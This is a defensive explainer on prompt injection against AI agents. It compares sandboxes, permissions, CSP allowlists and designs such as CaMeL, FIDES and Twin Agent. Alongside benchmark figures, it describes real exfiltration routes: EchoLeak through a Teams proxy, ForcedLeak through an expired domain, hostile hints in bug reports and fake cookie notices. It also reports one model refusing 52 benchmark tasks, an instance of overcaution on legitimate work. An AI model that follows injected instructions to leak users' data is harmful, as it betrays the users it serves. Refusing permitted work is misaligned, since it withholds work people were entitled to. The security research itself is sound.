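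CSP also relies on probability, since an attacker could guess a nonce, but the odds can be calculated without running a test. Each guess at a random 128-bit nonce has a one in 2^128 chance of success, or roughly one in 3 × 10^38, and neither clever wording nor an earlier failed guess improves those odds. For a language model, the attack success rate is an estimate from particular attackers on particular tasks, and a better attacker can raise it without any change to the model, as happened when the rate for Meta-SecAlign went from 2.2% to 78.8%.

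### What lower rates are worth

Defenders can argue that making attacks too expensive is enough, even if they remain possible. Chen and colleagues measured the cost of the adaptive AgentDojo attacks. The average successful attack on their model cost $34.90, up from $5.92, and needed 227 queries instead of 109. These averages leave out failed attacks, which an attacker also has to pay for. Chen and colleagues argue that their results weaken the claim that "you cannot rely on a model to be secure", although they recommend classifiers and sandboxes as additional layers.

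The cost argument applies best to crude attacks sent in bulk, which make up most of what researchers have found on the public web. It applies less well to an attacker who would spend $35 to get a particular company's invoices. The price is also falling. Chen and colleagues have released a cheaper version of the adaptive test, which can make 800 attempts at each of the 80 AgentDojo cases for less than $200, or about $2.50 a case. They suggest that developers could raise the price again by having their strongest models refuse to help write injections. Several leading models already refuse, but others still help.

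Besides costing money, attempts against a live system can attract attention. Willison describes a challenge to extract a secret from an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. People made 6,000 attempts and none succeeded, but the volume of messages got the assistant's Google account suspended. In a laboratory, the attacker can usually query the model hundreds of times without anyone intervening, so laboratory success rates may overstate the danger to a service that watches for repeated attacks. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the same model avoids being noticed, at least until the final attempt.

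The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a successful injection would do. One failure in several thousand emails may be tolerable if the injection only moves a meeting to the wrong day, since the user can move it back. That rate is harder to accept if the assistant could send invoices to a stranger, because nobody can recall them. Willison accepts that training has made injections much harder, but still advises against deploying a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

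## Sandboxes, permissions and limits on outgoing data

Developers who expect some injections to succeed can limit what an agent does afterwards. Operating systems have long confined each ordinary program to certain files and connections, because any program may be faulty or hostile. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*.

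### The model as an untrusted user

Pirch and colleagues compare the language model to a computer's user, whom an attacker may trick into doing something harmful. The agent's tools correspond to system calls, the fixed requests through which a program gets the operating system to read a file or open a connection. The runtime, their term for the ordinary code around the model, corresponds to the kernel, the core of the operating system that grants or refuses those requests. They argue that the runtime should keep enforcing its policy when an injection manipulates the model, just as a computer should stay secure when its user falls for a phishing email.

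Pirch and colleagues also compare defences against prompt injection with data execution prevention, the processor feature that stops data from running as code. A model has no separate operation for obeying text that could be blocked in the same way, and they conclude that filtering and training don't provide a robust boundary. But when the model requests a tool call, ordinary code can check that request. They therefore want policy checks outside the model, along with labels that record where each piece of data came from. A hostile email may change what a mail assistant requests, but the runtime will still block any request the policy forbids.

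### What a sandbox protects

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which software can reach only the resources somebody has explicitly allowed. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, for example, puts a sandbox around OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can work with files, mail and messaging accounts. Inside the sandbox, the agent can't change its own configuration or read stored credentials, and a separate program blocks connections that the sandbox's policy doesn't allow.

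Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and two similar agents, with up to three attempts at each. Five of the attacks targeted things a sandbox should protect, such as the agent's code and the passwords on the machine. The table leaves out attacks that didn't apply to a particular agent.

| Agent | Protection | Sandbox attacks that worked | All attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
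| OpenClaw | No sandbox by default | 5 of 5 | 16 of 16 |
| NemoClaw | Whole agent in a sandbox | 1 of 5 | 11 of 16 |
| IronClaw | Individual tools in sandboxes | 1 of 5 | 7 of 12 |
| Nanobot | Small program, optional sandbox switched on | 0 of 5 | 7 of 15 |

NemoClaw runs the same OpenClaw software, so the fall from five successful attacks to one is good evidence for sandboxing. However, 10 of the 11 other attacks still worked on NemoClaw. Some of these exploited the lack of any barrier between users of the same agent to obtain another user's secrets.

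The attackers in this study mostly made their requests openly through a messaging channel or installed a malicious add-on, and the model, Qwen3.5, generally cooperated. The results therefore describe the controls around the model, not how often an injection would succeed. With GPT-5.5 instead, only five of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw worked, although the researchers didn't adapt the others to the new model. On IronClaw, the number of successful attacks fell only from seven to six.

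### Authority that lies in an account

Two attacks worked on all four agents when the agents ran on Qwen3.5. One obtained another user's secrets, and the other got the agent to send a message to somebody it had no reason to contact. A sandbox doesn't prevent such messages if the agent is supposed to have access to a messaging account.

The mail assistant has the same problem. Suppose it runs on an isolated machine with no files and can connect only to the user's mail provider. That connection is enough for the stranger's injection to work, because the invoices are on the provider's servers and the request to forward them comes from software with a valid credential. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions the agent has authority to take.

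Narrower tools can help by applying the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. Pirch and colleagues give the example of a weather add-on, which has no need to read private email. For the meeting on Thursday, a developer could give the assistant a search tool that returns only messages about the meeting and a sending tool that accepts only the addresses on the invitation. The model could still try to retrieve the invoices, but no tool would fetch them. However, the same tools would be useless for the next task, so somebody has to anticipate what each task will need. Pirch and colleagues found that detailed permissions are still uncommon. They also warn that restrictions on outgoing data have to cover every channel, because an attacker who can't use the web may be able to use email.

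Permissions can also be temporary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, discusses granting a permission for one task and revoking it as soon as the task ends. The Forum considers this promising but lists it as an open research question, partly because it is awkward for recurring jobs such as updating a calendar every day. A short-lived credential limits what a thief can do with it later, but it doesn't stop an attack in the stranger's email if the assistant reads the email while the credential is still valid.

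Some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which an agent works without the user's credentials. This mode suits research on the public web but not a mail assistant, which needs those credentials to read the user's mail.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The untrusted content carries instructions that make the agent send the private data to the attacker. If any of the three is missing, the theft fails even if the model is fooled.

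The mail assistant has all three, and so do many agents that nobody designed that way. Users can connect tools from different makers, and no maker can then protect the combination, even if each tool might be safe alone. Willison advises these users to avoid the combination entirely. The outgoing channel is usually the easiest of the three to remove, though it can take many forms. For example, any tool that loads a web address can put stolen data in the address.

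Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, such as human approval. Property C is broader than Willison's outgoing channel because it includes changes such as deleting a file or moving a meeting, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft. An agent's combination of properties can also change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the internet, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

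Either rule would protect the invoices, but at a cost to the user who wants help with Thursday's meeting:

| Restriction | How the assistant could work | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| No untrusted content | Reads mail only from trusted senders | It misses replies from new contacts |
| No private data | Works in an account without private mail | The user has to copy the attendees' replies into it |
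| No outgoing data | Moves the meeting in the user's own calendar | The user has to tell everyone the new time |
| No outgoing data or changes | Suggests a time and drafts the announcement | The user has to move the meeting and send the mail |

The third row satisfies Willison's rule, but only the fourth satisfies Meta's if the assistant reads both private and untrusted mail without supervision.

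Untrusted content is hard to exclude. In *Agents Rule of Two*, mbgsec's notes on Meta's post, a security practitioner points out that an inbox holds both hostile and private messages, and asks how software is supposed to tell them apart. A list of trusted senders only partly solves this, because a colleague might unknowingly forward a hostile message. Removing private data instead would make a mail assistant much less useful.

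The more practical option is to restrict where mail can go. Meta suggests allowing new messages only to trusted recipients, which would exclude the stranger. But even a message to a trusted recipient can leak data. Willison's posts tagged *lethal-trifecta* include a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. The messages could contain images from outside websites, so when the user opened one, the mail program could leak data to an attacker by loading the images.

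Meta doesn't present its rule as complete protection. The rule doesn't cover less serious effects, such as false information in an answer. An assistant that can't send anything could still repeat to the user a hostile email's false claim that everyone prefers Tuesday.

### Human confirmation

Under Meta's rule, the mail assistant can keep all three properties if the user approves its actions. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* record a similar decision in August 2025. To reduce the risk of prompt injection, the company switched on confirmation for Agentforce actions such as cancelling an order or resetting a password, and told customers to expect more approval requests.

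People who have approved many harmless requests may stop reading them and miss one that should look wrong, such as a request to forward invoices to an unknown address. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, its programming agent, in a study that Willison described in August 2026. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

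Paid testers may take less care with a trial project than with their own work. Anthropic was also using the result to support making "auto mode", in which software decides whether to allow an action, the default for most Claude Code plans. But even if people were three times as careful with their own projects, more than half would still have approved the command.

Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In a separate prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but wants more independent evidence, because a harmful command can look like a normal step in setting up a project. For containment, the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode would have missed matter more than its lead over the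 testers.

Confirmation is more useful when it is rare and specific. Pirch and colleagues warn that users tire of approving actions and tend to grant more access than necessary, as they do on mobile phones. They recommend permissions that people can understand and connect with something the agent visibly does. For instance, the mail assistant could write to people on the meeting invitation without asking and request approval only for other addresses. The Frontier Model Forum is concerned that prompts people click through may create an "illusion of oversight", which could be worse than no prompts if designers relax other controls because of them.

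### CSP headers on AI assistants

Many assistants display their answers on a web page, so a browser can enforce a real Content Security Policy (CSP) against some leaks. If an injection makes the model include an image whose address contains private data, the browser automatically requests the image and sends that data to the attacker's server. The `img-src` directive can block this request. A link can leak data in the same way, but only if somebody clicks it. CSP doesn't control where ordinary links lead, so companies have to remove dangerous links by other means.

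Microsoft 365 Copilot had such a policy in 2025, when researchers at Aim Security found the flaw they named EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes it. An attacker only had to send the victim an email. When the victim later asked Copilot a question that seemed related to the email, Copilot retrieved it and followed its instructions. Anything in Copilot's context window could leak, including the chat history and material from the victim's mailbox, files and Teams conversations.

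Several defences failed before the policy came into play. Microsoft's classifier missed the email because its instructions seemed to be addressed to a human reader. Copilot normally removed links and images that pointed outside the organisation, but its software overlooked an alternative notation for them. The browser then checked the image's address against a list with 29 different entries, of which these are four:

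```
img-src *.sharepoint.com *.teams.microsoft.com *.bing.com media.licdn.com
```

The policy's list of approved addresses had 29 entries, and 11 of them used an asterisk, which covers every subdomain. The attacker's own server wasn't on the list, so the browser refused to contact it. But the researchers found that an approved Teams service would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the data on to the attacker's server. A SharePoint service had a similar weakness, although the victim would first have had to accept an invitation.

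Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, according to Willison (2025). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to Information Security Buzz. Microsoft assigned it the identifier CVE-2025-32711. The company said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that users didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack before the fix.

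The second case, ForcedLeak, affected Agentforce, which works with the customer records companies keep in Salesforce. Noma Security found that an attacker could put instructions in a public web form for prospective customers. When Agentforce later processed the form, it followed both the employee's instructions and the attacker's hidden ones (The Hacker News, 2025). It could then retrieve other prospective customers' information, such as email addresses, and send it out in a request for an image.

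Salesforce's policy also restricted images, but it still approved every subdomain of `my-salesforce-cms.com`, whose registration had expired. Noma's researchers registered the domain and received the data on their own server. According to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, Salesforce introduced a new restriction on 8 September, and Noma published its findings on 25 September.

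Salesforce recovered the domain, corrected the CSP header and added a restriction called Trusted URLs, which stops its agents from sending output to addresses that aren't on an approved list. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* describes one product that removes web addresses by default until an administrator approves them. The check happens before the browser receives the answer, so it can cover links as well as images, but it still depends on somebody choosing the right addresses.

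### Familiar weaknesses in the lists

Both flaws resemble ones researchers had already found in websites' script policies. Weichselbaum and colleagues showed that approving a host means approving everything it offers, which is how the Teams service in EchoLeak became a confused deputy. Roth and colleagues found websites that trusted expired domains, as Salesforce did.

Other assistants have had similar problems. Willison's posts tagged *exfiltration-attacks* describe three more cases, shown here with EchoLeak and ForcedLeak:

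| Product | Approved destination | Why it was unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A Teams service | It fetched other addresses on request |
| Salesforce Agentforce | An expired domain | Anyone could register it |
| Google Antigravity | `webhook.site` | Anyone could use it to record incoming requests |
| Superhuman AI | `docs.google.com` | It hosted forms that saved the data they received |
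| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's own interface for developers | It accepted uploads to an attacker's account |

Superhuman's list was part of a CSP header, like the first two. The lists for Antigravity and Claude Cowork applied the same idea to the agent's own connections.

The Superhuman and Claude Cowork cases show that a list that names only hosts can't distinguish an attacker's account from a victim's account on the same website. Salesforce's instructions for Trusted URLs use `docs.google.com` as their example of an address to approve. Administrators can approve it without allowing images, because the image policy is a separate setting. PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security services, advises administrators to block images unless they are needed, and to avoid wildcards that cover websites where anyone can post content.

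Outgoing data is in one respect harder to control than scripts. An attacker can get around a list of approved script hosts only if one of them returns code the attacker can use, but can steal data through any approved host that records or forwards requests.

Websites could replace their lists of script hosts with nonces, but CSP has no nonces for images. Adding them wouldn't solve the problem by itself. A website's developers know which scripts they meant to include, but an assistant's software would have to decide which images in an answer should get a nonce, when the same model wrote all their addresses.

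The policies still made theft harder. Because of the image restriction, the EchoLeak researchers had to find a weakness in Microsoft's approved services instead of sending data to any server they chose. Microsoft could then close that route without making Copilot immune to injections.

### Checking the whole address

A stricter approach is to prevent the model from opening addresses it has composed itself. The tool that Claude's chat application uses to open web pages was meant to accept only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. Willison admired this design because ordinary code enforces it. If the model adds stolen data to an address, the result no longer matches an allowed address, so the tool should reject it.

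In July 2026, Willison reported Ayush Paul's finding that the tool also accepted links from pages it had already opened. An attacker could therefore put several links on a page and learn something from which one the model chose. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting the tool follow such links, so Claude lost a convenient way to move between pages. The Frontier Model Forum describes a related safeguard that stops agents from automatically opening addresses that aren't already in a public index.

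OpenAI offers a broader restriction, Lockdown Mode, as an optional setting. It reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026 and limits outgoing requests that could carry sensitive data. OpenAI says that injections can still reach the model through cached pages or uploaded files and make its answers less accurate. Willison likes the mode's deterministic checks, but infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against someone determined to steal data. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, recommends Lockdown Mode for people whose position or work puts them at higher risk, and says it is "not meant for everyone" because it makes ChatGPT less useful.

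## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

Permissions and address lists limit what an agent can do if its model follows an attacker's instruction. Software can also keep the attacker's text away from the model that chooses the actions, by controlling which text enters each model's context window. This does not make the model any better at separating instructions from data.

### Two models and a controller

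Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two language models and a controller. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker may control everything it writes. The controller is ordinary software that stores untrusted text under names and passes the names around. When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant works like this:

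1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the summary appears on the user's screen.

The privileged model has received only the two names, which work much like the question mark in a parameterised query. If the email contains an instruction to forward invoices, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only write a bad summary.

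Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. An attacker could also trick the user into pasting hostile text into a request.

The pattern has another gap, which Willison learned of two years later. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to send the document to whatever address the quarantined model finds. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then carries out the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

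### CaMeL checks the values as well as the steps

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich pointed out this gap in 2025 and published a design that addresses it, called CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it turns the user's request into a small program. For Thursday's meeting, the privileged model might write something like this, having seen only the request and the descriptions of the tools:

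```
replies = search_mail("Thursday meeting")
slot    = ask_quarantined("Find a time that suits everyone", replies, output=Time)
event   = move_event("Thursday meeting", slot)
send_mail(to=event.participants, body="The meeting is now at " + slot)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The first line fetches the stranger's email along with the real replies. The second gives them all to the quarantined model, which has to return a time. The stranger's instruction to forward the invoices fails because no line of the program searches for invoices, and nothing in an email can add a line that does.

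A request that does involve an invoice needs more protection. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the March invoice to the accountant, whose address is in a recent email:

```
email   = search_mail("accountant's address")
address = ask_quarantined("Find the accountant's address", email, output=EmailAddress)
invoice = get_file("March invoice")
send_mail(to=address, body=invoice)
```

The stranger's email might now lead the quarantined model to return the stranger's address. The dual-LLM pattern would send the invoice there. CaMeL's interpreter keeps labels, called capabilities, on every value. They record the value's sources and its permitted readers, and a value computed from others inherits their labels. Just before the last line, the labels might be:

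| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `address` (the stranger's) | an email | user, stranger |
| `invoice` | the user's files | user, accountant |

The interpreter checks a policy before every tool call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these policies as Python functions that take the requested call, its arguments and their labels, and return "allow" or "deny". A policy for `send_mail` can require every recipient to be a permitted reader of the content. The stranger isn't a permitted reader of the invoice, so whatever the email says, the interpreter refuses to send the invoice or asks the user first.

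### Two labels in FIDES

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, an older technique in which software labels data and restricts where data with each label may go. Microsoft's FIDES also uses it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data an integrity label, for whether it can be trusted, and a confidentiality label, for who may read it:

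| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's email | untrusted | user, stranger |
| The invoice | trusted | user, accountant |
| Any text made from both | untrusted | user |

A combination is trusted only if all its parts are, and only people who may read every part may read the whole.

These rules restrict an ordinary agent heavily. Nobody can tell which part of the context window influenced a tool call, so the call has to inherit the labels of everything in the window. Once the agent reads one email from a stranger, all its later calls are untrusted. A policy that allows only trusted calls to have consequences would protect the invoices, but it would also stop the agent from moving the meeting.

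FIDES therefore hides data that would make the planning model's context less trusted. It stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. It can do this for each field separately, so the model might see an email's date but not its text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that keeping such data out of the planner's context, as CaMeL also does, allows more flexible control over where information goes.

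Unlike CaMeL, FIDES has the planning model choose one tool call at a time, so the model can respond to some of what it finds. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The quarantined model first returns yes or no to the planning model. An answer limited to yes or no is very unlikely to carry an injection, so a policy can allow the planning model to continue. The quarantined model then extracts the date and participants into a variable, and the planning model passes the variable to the calendar without reading it. Willison describes a similar pattern for searching files, in which a separate model reads each file and returns only whether the file is relevant.

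### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have mostly tested these designs on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues also used for SecPO. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack account, with 97 legitimate tasks and about 35 attack goals. A tester pairs each task with the attack goals from the same setting, and ordinary code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

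*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 41.5% of attacks worked on an undefended agent and none worked on CaMeL. But CaMeL completed only 30.9% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 61.9% for the undefended agent. To save money, Hu and colleagues gave CaMeL three attempts at each task instead of the usual ten. The original CaMeL paper reported a completion rate of about 35%.

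Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with them switched on. This result depends on correct labels. The researchers marked as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack uses. A company can't do that if it doesn't know where the next attack will appear.

The next table shows the share of legitimate tasks that the GPT-4o agents completed when nobody attacked them. The last row gives the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

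| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Tasks whose steps depend on the data | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

Hiding untrusted data recovered some of the task completions lost to the policies, except in the travel setting, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble working with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking failures were intentional, because those tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are meant to prevent.

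### What the designs guarantee

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) adapts control-flow integrity from conventional programs to agents. An agent has this property if every tool call follows a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. In CaMeL, which has this property, an email can influence which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a step. CaMeL also guarantees that the interpreter checks every tool call against the policy. Both guarantees hold however an injection is worded, even if it completely controls the quarantined model.

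They rest on several assumptions:

- The user's request, the developer's instructions and the descriptions of the tools are trustworthy.
- The labels are right, and the policy expresses what the user and the developer want.
- The interpreter has no relevant bugs, and the agent has no way to act without it.

Neither guarantee covers the privileged model's own mistakes. It may misunderstand an honest request and write the wrong program.

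The assumption about bugs is a real concern. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, *The LLMbda Calculus* identified a gap in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels through conditions. A simplified program shows the problem:

```
urgent = False
if mentions_lawyer(email):
    urgent = True
```

If the email doesn't mention a lawyer, the second assignment never runs, so `urgent` may keep its trusted label even though its value depends on the email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formally models such systems and proves that, within the model, changes to untrusted data can't influence any value that tests as trusted. An implementation gets the same protection only if it tracks conditions correctly.

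FIDES guarantees a more limited property called explicit secrecy. It prevents the agent from copying secret data to a forbidden place, but the agent can still reveal something about the data through its choice of actions. For example, if the agent messages a supplier only when an invoice exceeds £1,000, the supplier can infer from a message that the invoice is above that amount. If FIDES prevented every such leak, an agent could hardly send anything out after reading secret data. Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive, and note that web browsers have made a similar compromise.

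### When one agent instructs another

Many newer systems divide work among several agents, and CaMeL's guarantee can be lost between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent coordinated a database agent and a notification agent. Each of the three ran its own instance of CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. Text injected into the database contained instructions to send the applicants' data to an outside email address.

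The coordinating agent correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted. But it then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose privileged model treats any request as coming from its user. The notification agent wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and to the attacker.

The repair is similar to the one for SQL injection. In an example based on another of their tests, the coordinating agent passes on some feedback that contains untrusted text:

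```
before:  slack_agent("Send Dora this message: " + feedback)

after:   slack_agent("Send the content to the recipient.",
                     {recipient: "Dora", content: feedback})
```

In the second version, the receiving agent's privileged model sees only the sentence. The extended interpreter rejects any request whose instruction contains text from a tool, and the labels travel with the values to the other agent.

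To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with the extended version. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so these fixed attacks are no longer much of a test for the strongest models. The legitimate tasks show what the protection costs:

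| Model | No CaMeL | Separate CaMeLs | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, without refusals | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

The last row leaves out the 52 of 97 tasks that Claude Fable 5 refused, perhaps because it associated AgentDojo with attacks. The two newest models lost much less than the older ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that more capable models handle the restrictions better. They found the same tendency, with exceptions, on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks.

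### Plans that can't foresee the data

Most of the failures on legitimate tasks happened because the privileged model had to finish its program before anyone had seen the data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can call another tool, but a CaMeL agent can only do what its program allows for. In some of the maintenance tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar. The coordinating agent's program carried on with the wrong data because it had no step to check it. The privileged model also has to know the format of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers had to add the formats to the tools' descriptions.

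A program can include branches for some surprises, such as what to do if no time suits everyone for Thursday's meeting. But if the user says "do whatever Anna asks in her email", the privileged model can't write the steps without reading the email. Most benchmarks leave out context-dependent tasks like this one, and Wang and colleagues argue that this makes designs that keep outside text away from the planner look better than they are. None of the eight defences they tested was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time.

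*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two of CaMeL's designers, responds to the objection that fixed plans are too rigid. It applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model never sees the screen, although a planner would seem to need to see the result of every click. It writes a long program with many checks, such as whether a login page is open, and a quarantined model performs them using screenshots as the program runs. An average program had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four on AgentDojo, and about half of its steps never ran.

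Foerster and colleagues conclude that computer tasks are often more predictable than they look. They report that the protected agent kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but this is a generous estimate, based on 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude agent had completed. The protected agent completed 31 (28%) with its first program, and 62 (57%) only when the researchers allowed it five programs per task and counted a task as completed if any of them worked. A real user would need some way to pick the right program.

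Choosing one step at a time, as FIDES does, is more flexible but can use many more tokens. In the same study, CaMeL used 1.9 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, and a version based on FIDES used almost 30 times as many because it sent the whole history to the planning model again at each step. Foerster and colleagues also acknowledge that neither design can handle a task whose steps are specified in untrusted data.

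### Twin Agent's short hints

Twin Agent, published in July 2026, accepts a little more risk in exchange for flexibility. Its Explore Agent reads everything but can't take privileged actions, which are left to a Safe Agent that can't read untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a short hint about what to do next. Hu and colleagues limited hints to 100 or 200 characters, depending on the benchmark, and had another model check each one for injections.

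The mail assistant's Explore Agent could write "Everyone can make Tuesday at three" within the limit, but it could also fit in a request to forward the invoices. The design relies on the strongest models being hard to fool with so little text, especially when that text also has to get past the detector. Hu and colleagues say the design has no formal guarantee.

In their AgentDojo test, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of the legitimate tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL and slightly more than the undefended agent. Only 0.1% of attacks succeeded. They also tested it on SWE-bench, where agents fix real bugs in open-source software. They planted injections in the bug reports, which anyone can submit.

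| GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench | Faults repaired | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Two models, nothing passed between them | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |

The second design repaired nothing because the model that could change the code had no way to learn what the bug report said.

An adaptive attack did better. The researchers searched for short messages that might persuade the Safe Agent, then added an instruction to the bug reports telling the Explore Agent to pass one on. In single-step tests, the Explore Agent always complied, but the Safe Agent never acted on the message. Over whole tasks, hostile hints got past the detector in 57 of 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of the 232 (4.7%). When the researchers repeated those 11 tasks five times each, no attack succeeded, so they regard the earlier successes as random,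 but an attacker who can submit many bug reports could keep trying until one works.

Developers can adjust the limit on hint length. Longer hints helped the agent repair more faults but also let more attacks through. With a 100-character limit, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent. It needs much less preparation than CaMeL because nobody has to write policies or describe the format of each tool's results. However, its protection depends on how well current models resist short injections.

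### Somebody has to write the policies

CaMeL's designers say they haven't fully solved prompt injection, because users have to specify and maintain security policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, finds such policies hard to think through and is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to do it. Strict policies also lead to more approval requests, which people tend to stop reading.

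Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. If each attendee replied only to the user, only the user may read all the replies, so only the user may read a meeting time worked out from them. A strict policy would therefore stop the assistant from telling anyone else when Thursday's meeting is. A developer could use FIDES to make an exception for times and dates, because they hold so little information, but somebody has to notice the problem and decide that the exception is safe.

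Deriving such policies automatically is still an open problem. One standard policy wouldn't suit everyone, because people differ in what they are willing to share. Foerster and colleagues expect that a specially trained model would have to write at least some of the rules, and that model could get them wrong.

Two recent studies of CaMeL, by Foerster and colleagues and by Peters-Gill and colleagues, avoided the difficulty by switching the policies off. Peters-Gill and colleagues did so because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary. The results therefore measure the drawbacks of a fixed plan but not those of the policies. Both studies also leave out the protection that would stop an invoice from going to an address the attacker supplied. In Costa and colleagues' tests, switching the policies on reduced the share of tasks FIDES completed by 4.5 to 16.2 percentage points, depending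 on the setting.

CaMeLoT makes policies somewhat easier to work with. It translates CaMeL's program into a simplified model of all the paths it could take, and checks them against the policies before any tool runs. If a path breaks a policy, for example by messaging an address taken from untrusted text, the privileged model receives a description of that path and can write a better program, so the user doesn't have to wait for a long task to fail at its last step. Developers can also write policies about a whole run, such as requiring the agent to close every incident ticket it opens. The check handles loops conservatively, so it may reject some safe programs. While the program runs, CaMeL still has to check anything that depends on actual values.

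### False values in a sound plan

False information can mislead agents built this way, as it can any other agent. If the stranger falsely writes that everyone has agreed to meet on Sunday, the quarantined model might return Sunday. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary. A stricter policy could require the values in a tool call to be trusted as well, but then the assistant couldn't use the attendees' replies to choose a time.

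False information can also send a program down the wrong branch. The programs in Foerster and colleagues' study often included a step to close a cookie notice if one appeared. When the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, the agent clicked on it and went to a website the attacker had chosen. The researchers call this branch steering. They tried two defenses, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure and asking a second model to confirm what the first had seen, but found attacks that got past both. Stricter checks also blocked legitimate actions.

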